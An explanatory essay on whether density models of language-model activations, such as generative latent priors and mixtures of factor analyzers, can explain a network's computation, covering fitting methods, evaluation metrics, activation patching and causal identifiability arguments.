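# Can density models of activations explain a neural network's computation?

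## Activations, density models and what it takes to explain a computation

A density model of activations is a statistical model of a neural network's internal states. To build one, researchers run the network on a large body of text, record its activations (the vectors of numbers it computes partway through), and fit a model that either gives each vector a probability or generates new vectors like them. Two papers from early 2026 do this for language models. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng et al., 2026) introduces the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), a diffusion model that turns random noise into a plausible activation in small steps. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen et al., 2026) applies the mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical method from the 1990s that covers a space with many small Gaussian clouds.

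Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, disagree about whether a density model of activations can explain how a network computes its output. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an explanation.

### One token's path through a transformer

Take a language model that receives the text "The capital of France is". It splits the text into tokens (here, one per word) and looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called its embedding. Follow the vector that starts out at "France". A transformer, the design behind most current language models, changes this vector layer by layer, and it does so by addition. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, with learned weights that set how much each position contributes. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time: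 it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result and multiplies by a second matrix. So, leaving out some rescaling steps:

h after the layer = h before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls this equation to show that the vector at any layer is the original embedding plus everything the attention and MLP parts have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation, written h, is the value of such a vector at one layer and one position, which together are called its site. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position, "is", into a probability for every possible next token. The answer "Paris" depends on the word "France", so attention has to carry information from the position of "France" to the final position.

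Running a model once on this sentence yields five activations per layer, but Luo and colleagues wanted a billion. They ran two Llama models, one with about one billion parameters and the other with about eight billion, on documents from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. For every token except the marker that opens a document, they recorded the residual stream at the middle layer. Each record is a list of 2,048 numbers for the smaller model and 4,096 for the larger. At two bytes per number, the larger set would fill about eight terabytes, so they stored activations in a fixed-size buffer, trained on them and then discarded them.

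Each record is a point in space that depends on the text, the earlier positions and the network's weights. The density model receives only that point, without the text, the neighbouring activations, the weights or any information about what the network did next.

### Density, samples and latent variables

Suppose an activation had only two entries, so we could plot each recorded activation as a dot on a sheet of paper. Say the dots form two elongated clusters, tilted in different directions, with 70% of the dots in the left cluster and 30% in the right. The density p(h) is then the height of a surface above each point of the sheet. It is large over the clusters and close to zero elsewhere, and the total volume under this surface is one. Sampling means generating new dots that, over time, fill the same clusters in the same proportions.

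A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a recipe for making dots. For the two smudges the recipe could run as follows. Pick a smudge k, the left one with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.3. Pick a number z, which sets how far along the smudge's long axis the dot will lie. Then add a little noise, ε:

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the centre of the smudge and Wₖ is its long axis. If the right-hand smudge has its centre at (4, 1) and its axis is (2, 1), then z = 1.5 puts the dot at (7, 2.5), plus noise. Adding up all the ways the recipe could have produced a given dot gives the density there, and we can use Bayes's theorem to infer which smudge and z probably produced it. An MFA is this recipe with thousands of smudges and several axes for each.

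Both k and z belong to the statistical model, and whether anything in the network corresponds to them is a separate, empirical question. Shafran and colleagues note that when a region has two or more axes, rotating them within the subspace they span leaves the density exactly the same. The data can therefore determine the subspace but not the individual axes.

Two older tools also work on recorded activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then each next such direction at right angles to those already found. If the activations form two clusters that lie far apart, the first direction is roughly the line that joins them, which describes neither cluster. PCA also cannot return more directions than the space has dimensions, a handicap if, as many researchers suspect, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Sharkey,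 Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give this as a key reason why the field turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Ordinary PCA and the usual SAE return directions and a reconstruction, but they don't assign a probability to an activation h or provide a way to sample new ones.

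A density of activations is always relative to a corpus, because p(h) is the distribution of h obtained by drawing texts from some collection, running the network on them and recording h. If the same network is run on computer code instead of web pages, regions of high density will shift, shrink or vanish, even though the weights are unchanged. The term "natural distribution" therefore means little unless the corpus is named. For the GLP it is FineWeb, while Shafran and colleagues fitted their MFAs to 100 million activations from The Pile. The choice of corpus can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on text in chat format had one. This evidence concerns SAEs, but the same reasoning applies to any model of recorded activations, because a state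 that the corpus rarely produces gives the model few examples to fit.

### Description, function and algorithm

A perfect model of p(h) at the "France" token in the middle layer would show which activations occur there, and perhaps that country names form their own cluster. It would not show which attention and MLP components in earlier layers wrote the country into the vector, or how later layers use it. Activations may vary widely along a direction that every later weight matrix ignores, while a small change in another direction may determine the answer.

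The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* illustrates the gap between description and explanation with a bird guidebook. The guidebook's account of how a species looks may be accurate, but the entry calls it "merely descriptive" because it explains nothing that biologists want to understand about the bird's development or behaviour.

A network's input-output behaviour is not enough to identify its algorithm. The function a network computes is the pairing of inputs with outputs. Its algorithm is the series of steps and intermediate variables that leads from one to the other, and many algorithms can compute the same function. On a clock, for example, nine plus five is two. A person gets this by adding the numbers and subtracting twelve, but one can also treat each number as an angle, combine the angles by trigonometry and see where the hand points. Sharkey and colleagues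 mention a small transformer that learned this kind of addition by a Fourier method, similar to the one using angles, which researchers understood only in retrospect. They could not have identified the method from a list of the transformer's correct answers, because both methods give the same answers.

The same problem arises in medicine, where a randomised trial can show that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses this example to distinguish a causal relation from a mechanism. Philosophers disagree about how much detail a mechanism needs. Carl Craver regards the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as only a sketch, because it gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane but left out the molecular machinery that opens and closes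 them. Others reply that omitting detail can make an explanation better. Anyone who has a neural network's weights has the full detail, but a list of several billion weights would not help anyone understand the network. Any useful account has to omit most of that detail, and the disagreement is about what to keep.

### The causal standard

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Below, do(x) means that someone sets x to a value rather than just observing it.

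| Level | Form | A question about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(y given x) | When the activation at "France" lies in a certain region, how often does the network output "Paris"? |
| Intervention | P(y given do(x)) | If an experimenter sets that activation to a chosen value, what does the network output? |
| Counterfactual | P(y had x been different, given what in fact happened) | In this run the output was "Paris". What would it have been with the activation for "Italy" in place? |

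Answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, so purely observational data are not enough to determine what an intervention would do. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named this scheme the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates the accompanying theorem that two causal models can match on everything at a lower level and still, in general, differ at a higher one.

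Neural networks suit this scheme unusually well. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same time, but an experimenter can rerun a network on the same input with one number changed and everything else identical. Experiments can therefore answer even counterfactual questions about a particular run. This requires running the network, however, because recorded activations contain only associations.

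In James Woodward's account of explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C. An explanation consists of a general relation between C and E, together with the actual value of C, and the relation must also imply how E would have differed had C been different. For example, Coulomb's law and the shape of a long, straight, charged wire explain the strength of the electric field around it, and the same law also gives the field for a wire bent into a loop or flattened into a plane. The wire's colour does not explain the field, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Similarly, a man's taking birth control pills does not explain why he doesn't become pregnant, because he would not become pregnant without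 them either.

Such relations hold over a limited range. Hooke's law, for example, stops predicting a spring's pull once the spring is stretched too far. Experiments that edit activations may have a similar limit. The network's layers learned to work on the activations that training text produces, so an edit that pushes h far outside that region (off-manifold) may cause behaviour that is weak evidence about ordinary runs.

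To pass Woodward's test, an explanation of the example must identify variables inside the network and give a rule that correctly predicts the output when those variables take other values. One candidate is that the network stores the country at this site and later layers look up its capital. This implies that changing the stored country to Italy will change the answer to "Rome".

### Activation patching

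The basic experiment for checking such a claim is activation patching. An experimenter runs the network on "The capital of Italy is" and saves the activation at one site, such as the position of "Italy" in layer 10. They then run it on "The capital of France is", replace the layer 10 activation at "France" with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run normally. If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", usually measured as a shift in the two tokens' relative probabilities, then the site held information that later layers used. If the output doesn't change, attention may already have copied the country to another position, or the network may have a second route to it. Repeating the swap at every layer and position maps where the information is at each stage.

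Some successes are trivial. A swap before the first layer just amounts to editing the prompt, and a swap at the final position after the last layer transplants the finished answer. More telling is the exchange of only a part of the vector. If P is the projection onto a chosen subspace, the patched activation is

h(France) + P[h(Italy) − h(France)]

and everything outside the subspace stays French. Suppose that this swap changes the capital which the network names, but that in a prompt about language the network still answers "French". The subspace then behaves like a variable for the capital alone, which is much closer to a step in an algorithm than "this site matters".

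Patching has weaknesses too. A whole activation encodes more than the country, so the two prompts should differ only in the country. Swapping part of an activation can create a vector that no natural input would produce. Barez and colleagues caution that researchers may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

### The two positions

Critics hold that even an accurate density model describes only which states occur, not the algorithm that produces and uses them. The weights carry out the computation, but p(h) does not include them. Much of the structure in recorded activations comes from the text, and a network may pass that structure along without using it, so a density model that fits well may reveal features of the activations but miss those of the network. Sharkey and colleagues raise a related objection to SAEs, which they say decompose the inputs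 and outputs of a network's mechanisms but not the mechanisms themselves. On this view, a finished density model still leaves the computation to be explained, and explaining it would require information that the density model does not contain.

Defenders of density models argue that these models help with the experiments an explanation requires. To intervene on a network, a researcher needs to know what to change and which new values are realistic, and a generative model with latent variables provides both. The researcher can infer the latent variables z for a recorded activation, change one part of z, generate the corresponding activation, put it into the network and observe the output. Each latent variable thus becomes a testable hypothesis, and sampling from the model supplies as many test cases as needed. The density does not need to contain the network's algorithm, because running the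 network itself shows how each change affects the output.

The papers that introduced these models to the field mostly make more modest claims than to have recovered an algorithm. Luo and colleagues call generative models of activations "a promising primitive for interpretability". They use them to move edited activations back towards natural ones so that the output stays fluent, and to provide units that pick out single concepts. Shafran and colleagues propose local regions as a unit of analysis for discovering concepts and controlling models. They come closer to explaining the computation when they intervene on parts of an MFA to test whether those parts isolate causal variables, such as the continent a city belongs to. A variable that passes this test may be part of an algorithm, but researchers would still have to find the steps before and after it.

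## How density models are fitted to activations and how well they fit

An MFA consists of regions and axes that a researcher can list and change one at a time, whereas a GLP is itself a large neural network. Most published scores measure how closely these density models match the activations, not how the language model uses those activations.

### How a GLP learns a distribution

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Luo and colleagues first rescale the recorded activations so that every entry has mean zero and variance one. For each training example they take one rescaled activation, z₀, and a vector ε of standard Gaussian noise, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

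zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

(In this notation z₀ is the activation itself, not a latent variable.) At t = 0 the mixture is the clean activation and at t = 1 it is pure noise. In between it moves along a straight line with the constant velocity

u = ε − z₀

The GLP is trained to predict u from zₜ and t by minimising the squared error. This method is flow matching, a variant of diffusion.

For a single entry with z₀ = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.25, the mixture is 1.25 and the velocity is −3. Going back 0.25 units of time recovers the activation, since 1.25 − 0.25 × (−3) = 2. But the GLP isn't given z₀ or ε, and an activation of 1 with noise of 2 would produce the same mixture with a velocity of 1. The prediction with the smallest expected error is the average velocity over all such combinations, weighted by their probability. To predict this average accurately, the GLP has to learn which activations are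 common and which are rare, even though it is never given a density to fit.

To generate an activation, the sampler starts from pure noise at t = 1 and moves towards t = 0 in steps. With û for the predicted velocity, a step from time t to an earlier time s is

zₛ = zₜ + û · (s − t)

Pure noise contains no information about any particular activation, so the best first prediction points towards the mean of all activations, and a sampler that took only one step would put every sample there. With many small steps, a sample moves towards one cluster, and later predictions move it further into that cluster. In Luo and colleagues' plots, samples made in a few steps missed parts of the real distribution, but with about 20 or more steps the samples' distribution looked like the real one.

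Each GLP is a stack of MLP blocks similar to Llama's. It has no attention because each training example is a single activation, with no others to attend to. Luo and colleagues trained four GLPs for the smaller Llama, with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters, and one with 3.4 billion for the larger Llama. They trained each on a billion FineWeb activations in a single pass, and the longest run took 5.6 days on one GPU. The largest GLP for the smaller Llama is about three times as large as the Llama model itself, yet it covers only one layer. Researchers won't come to understand Llama by reading the weights of a larger network, so any insight has to come from how they use the GLP.

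### Adding noise to an activation and removing it

A trained GLP can also alter an existing activation. The researcher mixes the activation with noise up to some intermediate time and runs the sampler from there, rather than from pure noise. Luo and colleagues start at t = 0.5, with equal parts of activation and noise, and take 20 steps. The noise preserves the activation's coarse properties but removes the finer ones, which the GLP fills in with values typical of activations resembling what is left. A later starting time adds more noise, so the GLP replaces more of the activation. The method comes from image editing, where it turns a crude collage into a plausible photograph. Here it is mainly used to bring an edited activation back on-manifold before the language model continues.

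"On-manifold" in this procedure means typical according to the GLP, and moving activations towards typical values can itself shift the output in a particular direction. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, trained GLPs on ESM-2, a family of networks that process a protein's amino acids much as a language model processes words. In a control without steering, they had ESM-2 rewrite a tenth of each protein for 30 rounds, once with the denoising step and once without. Without denoising, a standard score of hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water) rose by 0.35 in proteins that started low and fell by 0.28 in proteins that started high. With denoising, it rose by 1.15 and 0.54 respectively. A researcher who edits an activation, denoises it and sees the output change therefore can't attribute the whole change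 to the edit. The fair baseline is an unedited activation that has gone through the same denoising.

In the same experiments, the strongest edit raised the GLP's prediction error on the activations from 0.869 to 1.743, and one pass of denoising brought it back to 0.944. Because the GLP was used both to correct the activations and to measure the error, this result shows that the corrected activations are normal according to the GLP, but not whether they are normal for ESM-2.

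### Regions and coordinates in an MFA

The recipe for an MFA, with its distributions filled in, is

h = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + ε, with zₖ ~ N(0, I) and ε ~ N(0, Ψ)

where Ψ is a diagonal matrix: each entry of the activation has its own noise variance, which all regions share. Each region is then a Gaussian with centre μₖ and covariance Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ. If πₖ is the share of activations that region k produces, the density is

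p(h) = Σₖ πₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ)

Unlike a GLP, an MFA gives the density of any activation directly from a formula. Training adjusts the centres, axes, noise and shares by gradient descent to make the recorded activations as probable as possible.

Once trained, the model can work backwards from an activation to its latent variables. The probability that region k produced h, which Shafran and colleagues call the region's responsibility, is

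Rₖ(h) = πₖ N(h; μₖ, Cₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(h; μⱼ, Cⱼ)

In the earlier example of two smudges on a sheet of paper, the left one produces 70% of the dots and the right one 30%. Suppose the dot at (7, 2.5) has a density of 0.001 under the left smudge and 0.05 under the right. The responsibility of the right smudge is then 0.015 / 0.0157, or about 96%. The best estimate of the position inside the region is

ẑₖ = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(h − μₖ)

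With the centre at (4, 1), the axis (2, 1) and a noise variance of 0.5 in each entry, this gives z = 15/11, or about 1.36. The estimate is smaller than the value that generated the dot, 1.5, because values of z near zero are more probable under the model, and noise accounts for part of the displacement.

Shafran and colleagues trained twelve MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions with ten axes per region. They set the starting centres with K-means, a method that groups points around their nearest centre. The largest MFA for Llama has about 1.4 billion parameters, but a reader can inspect each region on its own, as one centre and ten axes.

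Some regions are narrow, such as one for the word "in" in varying contexts, and others cover a broad theme such as films. Gemma's regions are more often narrow, and Llama's are mostly broad. A single concept can also spread over several regions. The researchers used a language model to compare each of 670 regions with its three nearest neighbours. In these comparisons, 61% of the regions shared a theme with at least one neighbour, and 20% with all three.

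The density model doesn't name its regions, so researchers link them to concepts using information from outside the model. Shafran and colleagues had a language model describe each region from 25 texts that fit it well. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating concepts in activations, starts with a concept and uses labelled texts to find a matching region in an MFA of 9,000 regions. For each region, it takes the average responsibility on texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't, then keeps the region with the largest difference.

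A GLP does not describe an activation as compactly as an MFA does. Its latent variable, strictly speaking, is the noise vector from which sampling starts. That vector has as many entries as the activation, and no entry has a recognisable meaning. Luo and colleagues instead study intermediate values inside the GLP's MLP blocks, which they call meta-neurons. The GLP for the larger Llama has 98,304 of them. In an MFA, a researcher can change the region or one of ten coordinates and compute the new activation in one line. A GLP has no equally direct way to do this. The obvious candidate is to fix a meta-neuron at a chosen value during sampling, which Hinjos and Urcelay leave to future work.

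### Measuring the fit

Nobody can tell a good activation from a bad one by looking at it, as one can with a generated image, so researchers rely on summary measures. Luo and colleagues' first is the Fréchet distance. It compares two sets of activations through their means m and covariance matrices C:

FD = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

They computed it between 50,000 real activations and 50,000 generated ones. Two finite samples of real activations also differ a little, so the value would be slightly above zero even for a perfect model.

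| Fréchet distance to real activations | Llama 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Other real activations (floor) | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest GLP, generating from noise | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| SAE, rebuilding real activations | 1.99 | 6.91 |

For the smaller Llama, the GLP's distance is 2.4 times the floor and the SAE's is 9 times the floor. For the larger Llama, the ratios are 2.3 and 2.7, so the SAE does nearly as well. The SAE's task was easier, though, because it only had to reconstruct existing activations.

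The Fréchet distance depends only on means and covariances. A single broad Gaussian with the same overall mean and covariance as the two smudges would put many dots in the empty gap between them, yet its Fréchet distance to the real dots would be zero, apart from sampling error. Likewise, a single Gaussian fitted to the training activations should score close to the floor of 0.22, better than any GLP in the comparison. A density model should find clusters that PCA misses, but this measure can't show whether it has. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model fits well, although a poor score would still indicate a problem.

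Luo and colleagues also plot real and generated activations along the first two principal components. Such a plot reveals a missing cluster only if the cluster is visible in those two of the 4,096 directions. SAE reconstructions look similar to real activations on the same kind of plot, despite their larger Fréchet distance.

The GLP's training loss is a more demanding test, because predicting velocities well at every noise level requires the whole shape of the distribution. For the smaller Llama the loss followed a smooth curve:

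L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 · C^−0.169

Here C is the training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of activations. A model that always predicted zero would have a loss of about 2. The constant 0.52 is the estimated loss of a perfect model, which is above zero because even a perfect model can't determine exactly which part of a mixture is noise. The curve gives a loss of about 0.76 at the compute of the largest GLP. Halving the gap of 0.24 between that loss and a perfect model's would take roughly 60 times as much compute. Steering and probing scores improved as the loss fell, so the loss is a useful guide to which GLP will work better in practice.

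The loss has two weaknesses as a measure of how much of the distribution the GLP has captured. First, the value 0.52 is an extrapolation, and no GLP has reached it. Second, directions in which activations vary little contribute little to the loss, even if later layers depend on them heavily. A GLP could model such a direction badly and its loss could still lie close to the curve.

A third measure, the added loss, does use the language model. The researchers took real activations from the larger Llama, noised and denoised them with the GLP at t = 0.5, put them back at nearly every position and ran the remaining layers. The model's next-token prediction loss rose by 0.0513, compared with 0.1976 for SAE reconstructions. Assuming the losses use natural logarithms, as is conventional, perplexity (roughly, the number of tokens the model's prediction is spread across) rose by 5% and 22%. On the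 instruction-tuned version of Llama, which neither the GLP nor the SAE had been trained on, the added losses were 0.0860 for the GLP and 0.2224 for the SAE.

Unlike the other two tests, this one can detect the loss of information that later layers needed. It is less convincing as a comparison of the density model with the SAE, because the two methods restrict information differently. The experimenter chooses how much of the original activation survives the noise, and with no noise the added loss would be zero without any learning. The SAE has to represent every activation with a few active directions. The difference between 0.0513 and 0.1976 therefore reflects both the quality of the two models and how much each method restricts information. The score is also an average over tokens, so a detail that matters in one sentence in ten thousand barely affects it, and it doesn't show which part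 of the activation the later layers were using.

For the MFAs, Shafran and colleagues report the squared error of reconstruction on ten million activations from Wikipedia. K-means with the same number of regions had errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large, so the local axes capture structure that the centres alone do not. In the paper's table, the largest MFA had lower error than the SAEs at two of the four layers (4.477 against 4.595 at layer 18 of Gemma, and 0.004 against 0.023 at layer 8 of Llama), although the paper's text states that SAEs reconstruct better in all settings. Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the model assigns the right probabilities, which is the defining task of a density model. The MFA and GLP papers also have no measure of fit in common, so their results can't be used to determine which of the two fits better.

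### Using the density to spot unusual activations

A good density model should at least detect activations that the network would never produce. However, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual inputs, reviews several findings that the probabilities from deep generative models are unreliable for this purpose. One reason is that the points of highest density may lie where almost no samples fall. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, the density peaks at the origin, but practically every sample lies about 64 units away because there is far more volume at that distance. Under an MFA's own assumptions, the centre of each region likewise has the highest density in that region, but a typical activation never comes near it.

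Responsibilities can also mislead, because they always add up to one, even for an activation unlike anything in the corpus. Such an activation may seem to belong firmly to one region. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the MFA may assign it to the nearest region even though none fits, and that the reconstruction will be poor. Luo and colleagues suggest treating a high diffusion loss as a warning sign for unusual activations, but they don't test this.

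### Finding concepts in single units

Both papers also test whether the parts of their models correspond to concepts people recognise. Luo and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays baseball or whether one sentence contradicts another. For each task they shortlisted up to 512 units, fitted a simple classifier to each unit alone, chose the best on validation data and scored it on fresh examples. The score, AUC, is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then repeated this with classifiers that could use all units at once.

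| AUC over 113 tasks | 1B, one unit | 1B, all units | 8B, one unit | 8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Entries of the activation | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Llama's own MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| GLP meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The GLP does clearly better than the plain activation when only one unit is used, but the plain activation does just as well when all units are used. The GLP's advantage had to disappear, or nearly disappear, because the GLP computes its meta-neurons from the activation and some added noise, so they can't hold information about the text that the activation lacks. The GLP takes information that is spread over many entries of the activation and concentrates it in single meta-neurons.

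Hinjos and Urcelay tested this explanation on 110 annotated properties of proteins, such as belonging to a particular kind of domain. The best meta-neurons averaged 0.903 for a small ESM-2 and 0.932 for a larger one, while SAE features averaged 0.845 and 0.872. But a classifier with at most 20 SAE features matched the best meta-neuron in 94 of the 104 cases where the GLP had scored higher on the small network, and in 101 of 105 on the larger one. They conclude that the advantage is mostly "concentration, not new information". On ten continuous properties, such as molecular weight, the GLP scored higher only on the small network.

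None of these scores shows that the language model uses the concept. Meta-neurons belong to a second network, and no weight in Llama takes them as input. A baseball meta-neuron with an AUC of 0.99 shows that activations from texts about baseball players differ from activations from texts about other athletes, which is expected because the texts contain different names. Testing whether any later layer uses the difference requires an intervention. A control on a network with random weights can also help by showing how much of a probing score comes from the text alone.

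Shafran and colleagues' interpretability score adds up the lengths of the parts of an activation that judges found interpretable and divides by the total length of all its parts. An MFA splits an activation into two parts, the centre of its region and the offset from that centre, while an SAE splits it into many, one for each active direction. On 50 activations per method, the MFA averaged 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

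That is a big difference, but the two methods were tested differently. An SAE feature passed if a language model rated its description in Neuronpedia, a public database, as related to the text. An MFA offset passed if graduate students agreed that the activation and its nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the farthest points lacked. Poor descriptions in Neuronpedia would lower the SAEs' score even if the features themselves were easy to interpret. The results support the conclusion that MFA parts are fewer and easier to label, but they don't show that the network computes with those parts. Texts on one theme share words and contexts, and their activations may cluster for that reason alone.

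### Single tokens, single layers and other kinds of network

Luo and colleagues list three limits of the GLP. It models each token's activation independently, it can't be conditioned to generate activations of a given kind, and it covers the residual stream at only one layer. The first limit matters most for explaining a computation, because a model that treats the activations at "France" and "is" separately can't represent that they belong to the same sentence.

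They also trained one GLP on all 16 layers of the smaller Llama, with the layer number as an extra input. At the middle layer its Fréchet distance was 0.66, against 0.55 for the specialised model. This GLP still generates one activation at a time, for whichever layer the user specifies, and doesn't describe how an activation at layer 7 turns into one at layer 8. The MFAs have the same two limitations, since Shafran and colleagues fit a separate MFA at each layer to individual activations.

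The method carries over to other networks. For ESM-2, the GLPs' Fréchet distances were 2.4 times the floor on the smaller network and 3.9 times on the larger one, where the GLP had a fifth as many training activations. The loss fell more slowly with compute than it did for Llama, with an exponent of 0.056 instead of 0.169. However, Hinjos and Urcelay covered only about one order of magnitude of compute and treat the curve as a description, not a law.

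Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, fitted MFAs with 8,192 regions to two vision-language models, which process image patches and words of text in the same residual stream. They counted a region as mixed if neither patches nor words made up 80% of its activations. In LLaVA-1.5, layer 8 had no mixed regions, layer 16 had 55 and layer 29 had 472. In Qwen3-VL, layer 9 had 464, layer 18 had 61 and layer 27 had 128. The regions' coordinates also made it easier to match photographs with pictures of the written names of the objects in them. At the deepest layer they examined in Qwen3-VL, the best match among 1,000 candidates was correct 48.6% of the time with the coordinates and 14.9% with the raw activations.

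Kachko and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the two patterns. LLaVA receives the image only at its input, while Qwen3-VL also feeds visual information into several early layers, which could mix the two kinds of activation early on. They took this explanation from the published designs of the two networks, and could not have got it from the MFA. They acknowledge that the method does not identify the circuits that produce the regions. They propose tracing how attention and MLP layers form, merge and separate the regions, which requires the weights.

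## Theoretical arguments that a distribution leaves the algorithm undetermined

Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Network 1 copies them into its hidden state, h = (x₁, x₂), and outputs h₂. Network 2 has the hidden state h = (x₁, x₁·x₂) and outputs the product h₁·h₂. Because x₁·x₁ is always 1, this product equals x₂, so the two networks give the same output on every input. The table also shows the output each network computes after an experimenter flips the sign of h₁ and leaves h₂ unchanged.

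| x₁, x₂ | Network 1: h | Output | Output after flip | Network 2: h | Output | Output after flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 | (+1, +1) | +1 | −1 |
| +1, −1 | (+1, −1) | −1 | −1 | (+1, −1) | −1 | +1 |
| −1, +1 | (−1, +1) | +1 | +1 | (−1, −1) | +1 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | (−1, +1) | −1 | +1 |

In both networks, each of the four hidden states occurs on one of the four equally likely inputs. So p(h) = 1/4 for every state, and a perfect density model of Network 1 is also a perfect density model of Network 2. A researcher could learn from this model that each entry takes two values, that the entries are independent, and that the state carries two bits of information. But the researcher has to run the networks with h₁ flipped to find out that Network 1 does not use h₁, while Network 2 depends on it for every input.

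The flip turns each of the four states into another of the four, so it leaves the distribution unchanged. Every edited state also occurs in the network without editing, so off-manifold activations can't explain the difference.

Recording the outputs along with the hidden states would also distinguish these two networks, because the state (−1, −1) produces an output of −1 in Network 1 and +1 in Network 2. This works only because the output depends on h alone and every possible value of h occurs. But in a transformer, an activation at one site is one of many vectors that affect the output, and a corpus covers a tiny part of the values it could take. In any case, researchers fit density models such as the GLP and the MFA to activations without the outputs.

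Latent variables don't remove the ambiguity. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent random signs. The recipes h = (z₁, z₂) and h = (z₁, z₁·z₂) both generate the four states with the right probabilities. Under the second recipe, changing z₁ flips both entries of h. This reverses the output of Network 1 but leaves that of Network 2 unchanged, so z₂ alone stands for Network 2's output variable. Both recipes fit the activations perfectly, but each suits a different network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that unless further assumptions fix the latent variables, mixing them in any reversible way gives an equally good solution. For example, a model with one latent for speech and one for music can be replaced by an equally good model in which both latents blend the two. (For a density model, the distribution of the latents has to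 change to match.) The freedom to rotate the axes of an MFA region is a mild case of this.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025), by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations help to describe the statistics of the hidden states, as the entry h₁ does in Network 1. Features of the model are variables that the network's own computations use. Apollo suggests defining features of the activations more precisely as those that let someone describe the activations in the fewest bits, and features of the model as those that make the causal graph of the whole network as simple as possible, with few connections and separate modules for separate jobs.

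Density models describe the activations rather than the network's computation. An ideal code uses about −log₂ p(h) bits to encode an activation h at a fixed precision, so a density model that fits better also describes the activations in fewer bits. Apollo's researchers wrote mainly about SAEs, a year before the GLP and MFA papers, but they extended the argument to essentially any method that decomposes one layer's activations in isolation, and they gave four cases.

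Suppose the inputs to a network are pairs (x, y) that always lie on a complicated curve, but the network ignores this relationship and, say, adds x and y. Its activations will trace out the curve too. A density model has to reproduce the curve to fit well, although no step of the computation depends on it. Real text contains more such regularities than a finite network can learn to use, and many of them carry over to the activations. Apollo concludes that fully understanding a network's activations may be harder than understanding the network. A GLP may well use some of its capacity to model regularities that its language model never uses.

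A density model can divide up a structure differently from the network, even when the network uses that structure. For example, activations might lie along a curve in ten dimensions. (Apollo found a curve in the small language model GPT-2 that encodes each token's position in the text.) An SAE with 500 dictionary entries might cut this curve into 500 short segments. The later layers might use 100 directions that divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does, but divide a few stretches crucial to the output much more finely. An MFA can have the same problem, because training places its regions where activations are common, and activations may be rare on the stretches that require precision.

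Suppose a layer represents four objects: a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle. Even if later layers read colour and shape separately, an SAE with four entries will learn one entry per object, because its training rewards using few entries at a time and separate entries for colour and shape would require two per object. In a busier scene, separate entries can be sparser. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, a dictionary of colour-shape pairs would need nine active entries, while a dictionary of separate colours and shapes would need only six. In both cases, what the SAE learns depends on how many entries are active, not on what later layers read. If the four objects are equally common, the density has four equal peaks, like that of the hidden states of Networks 1 and 2, whether the network uses colours, shapes or whole objects.

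Apollo's last example concerns the by-products of a calculation. A small MLP approximates x² using ten neurons, each of which computes ReLU(ax + b), and outputs a weighted sum of their values. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of neuron values affects this sum, but PCA or an SAE would return a set of directions that probably doesn't include it.

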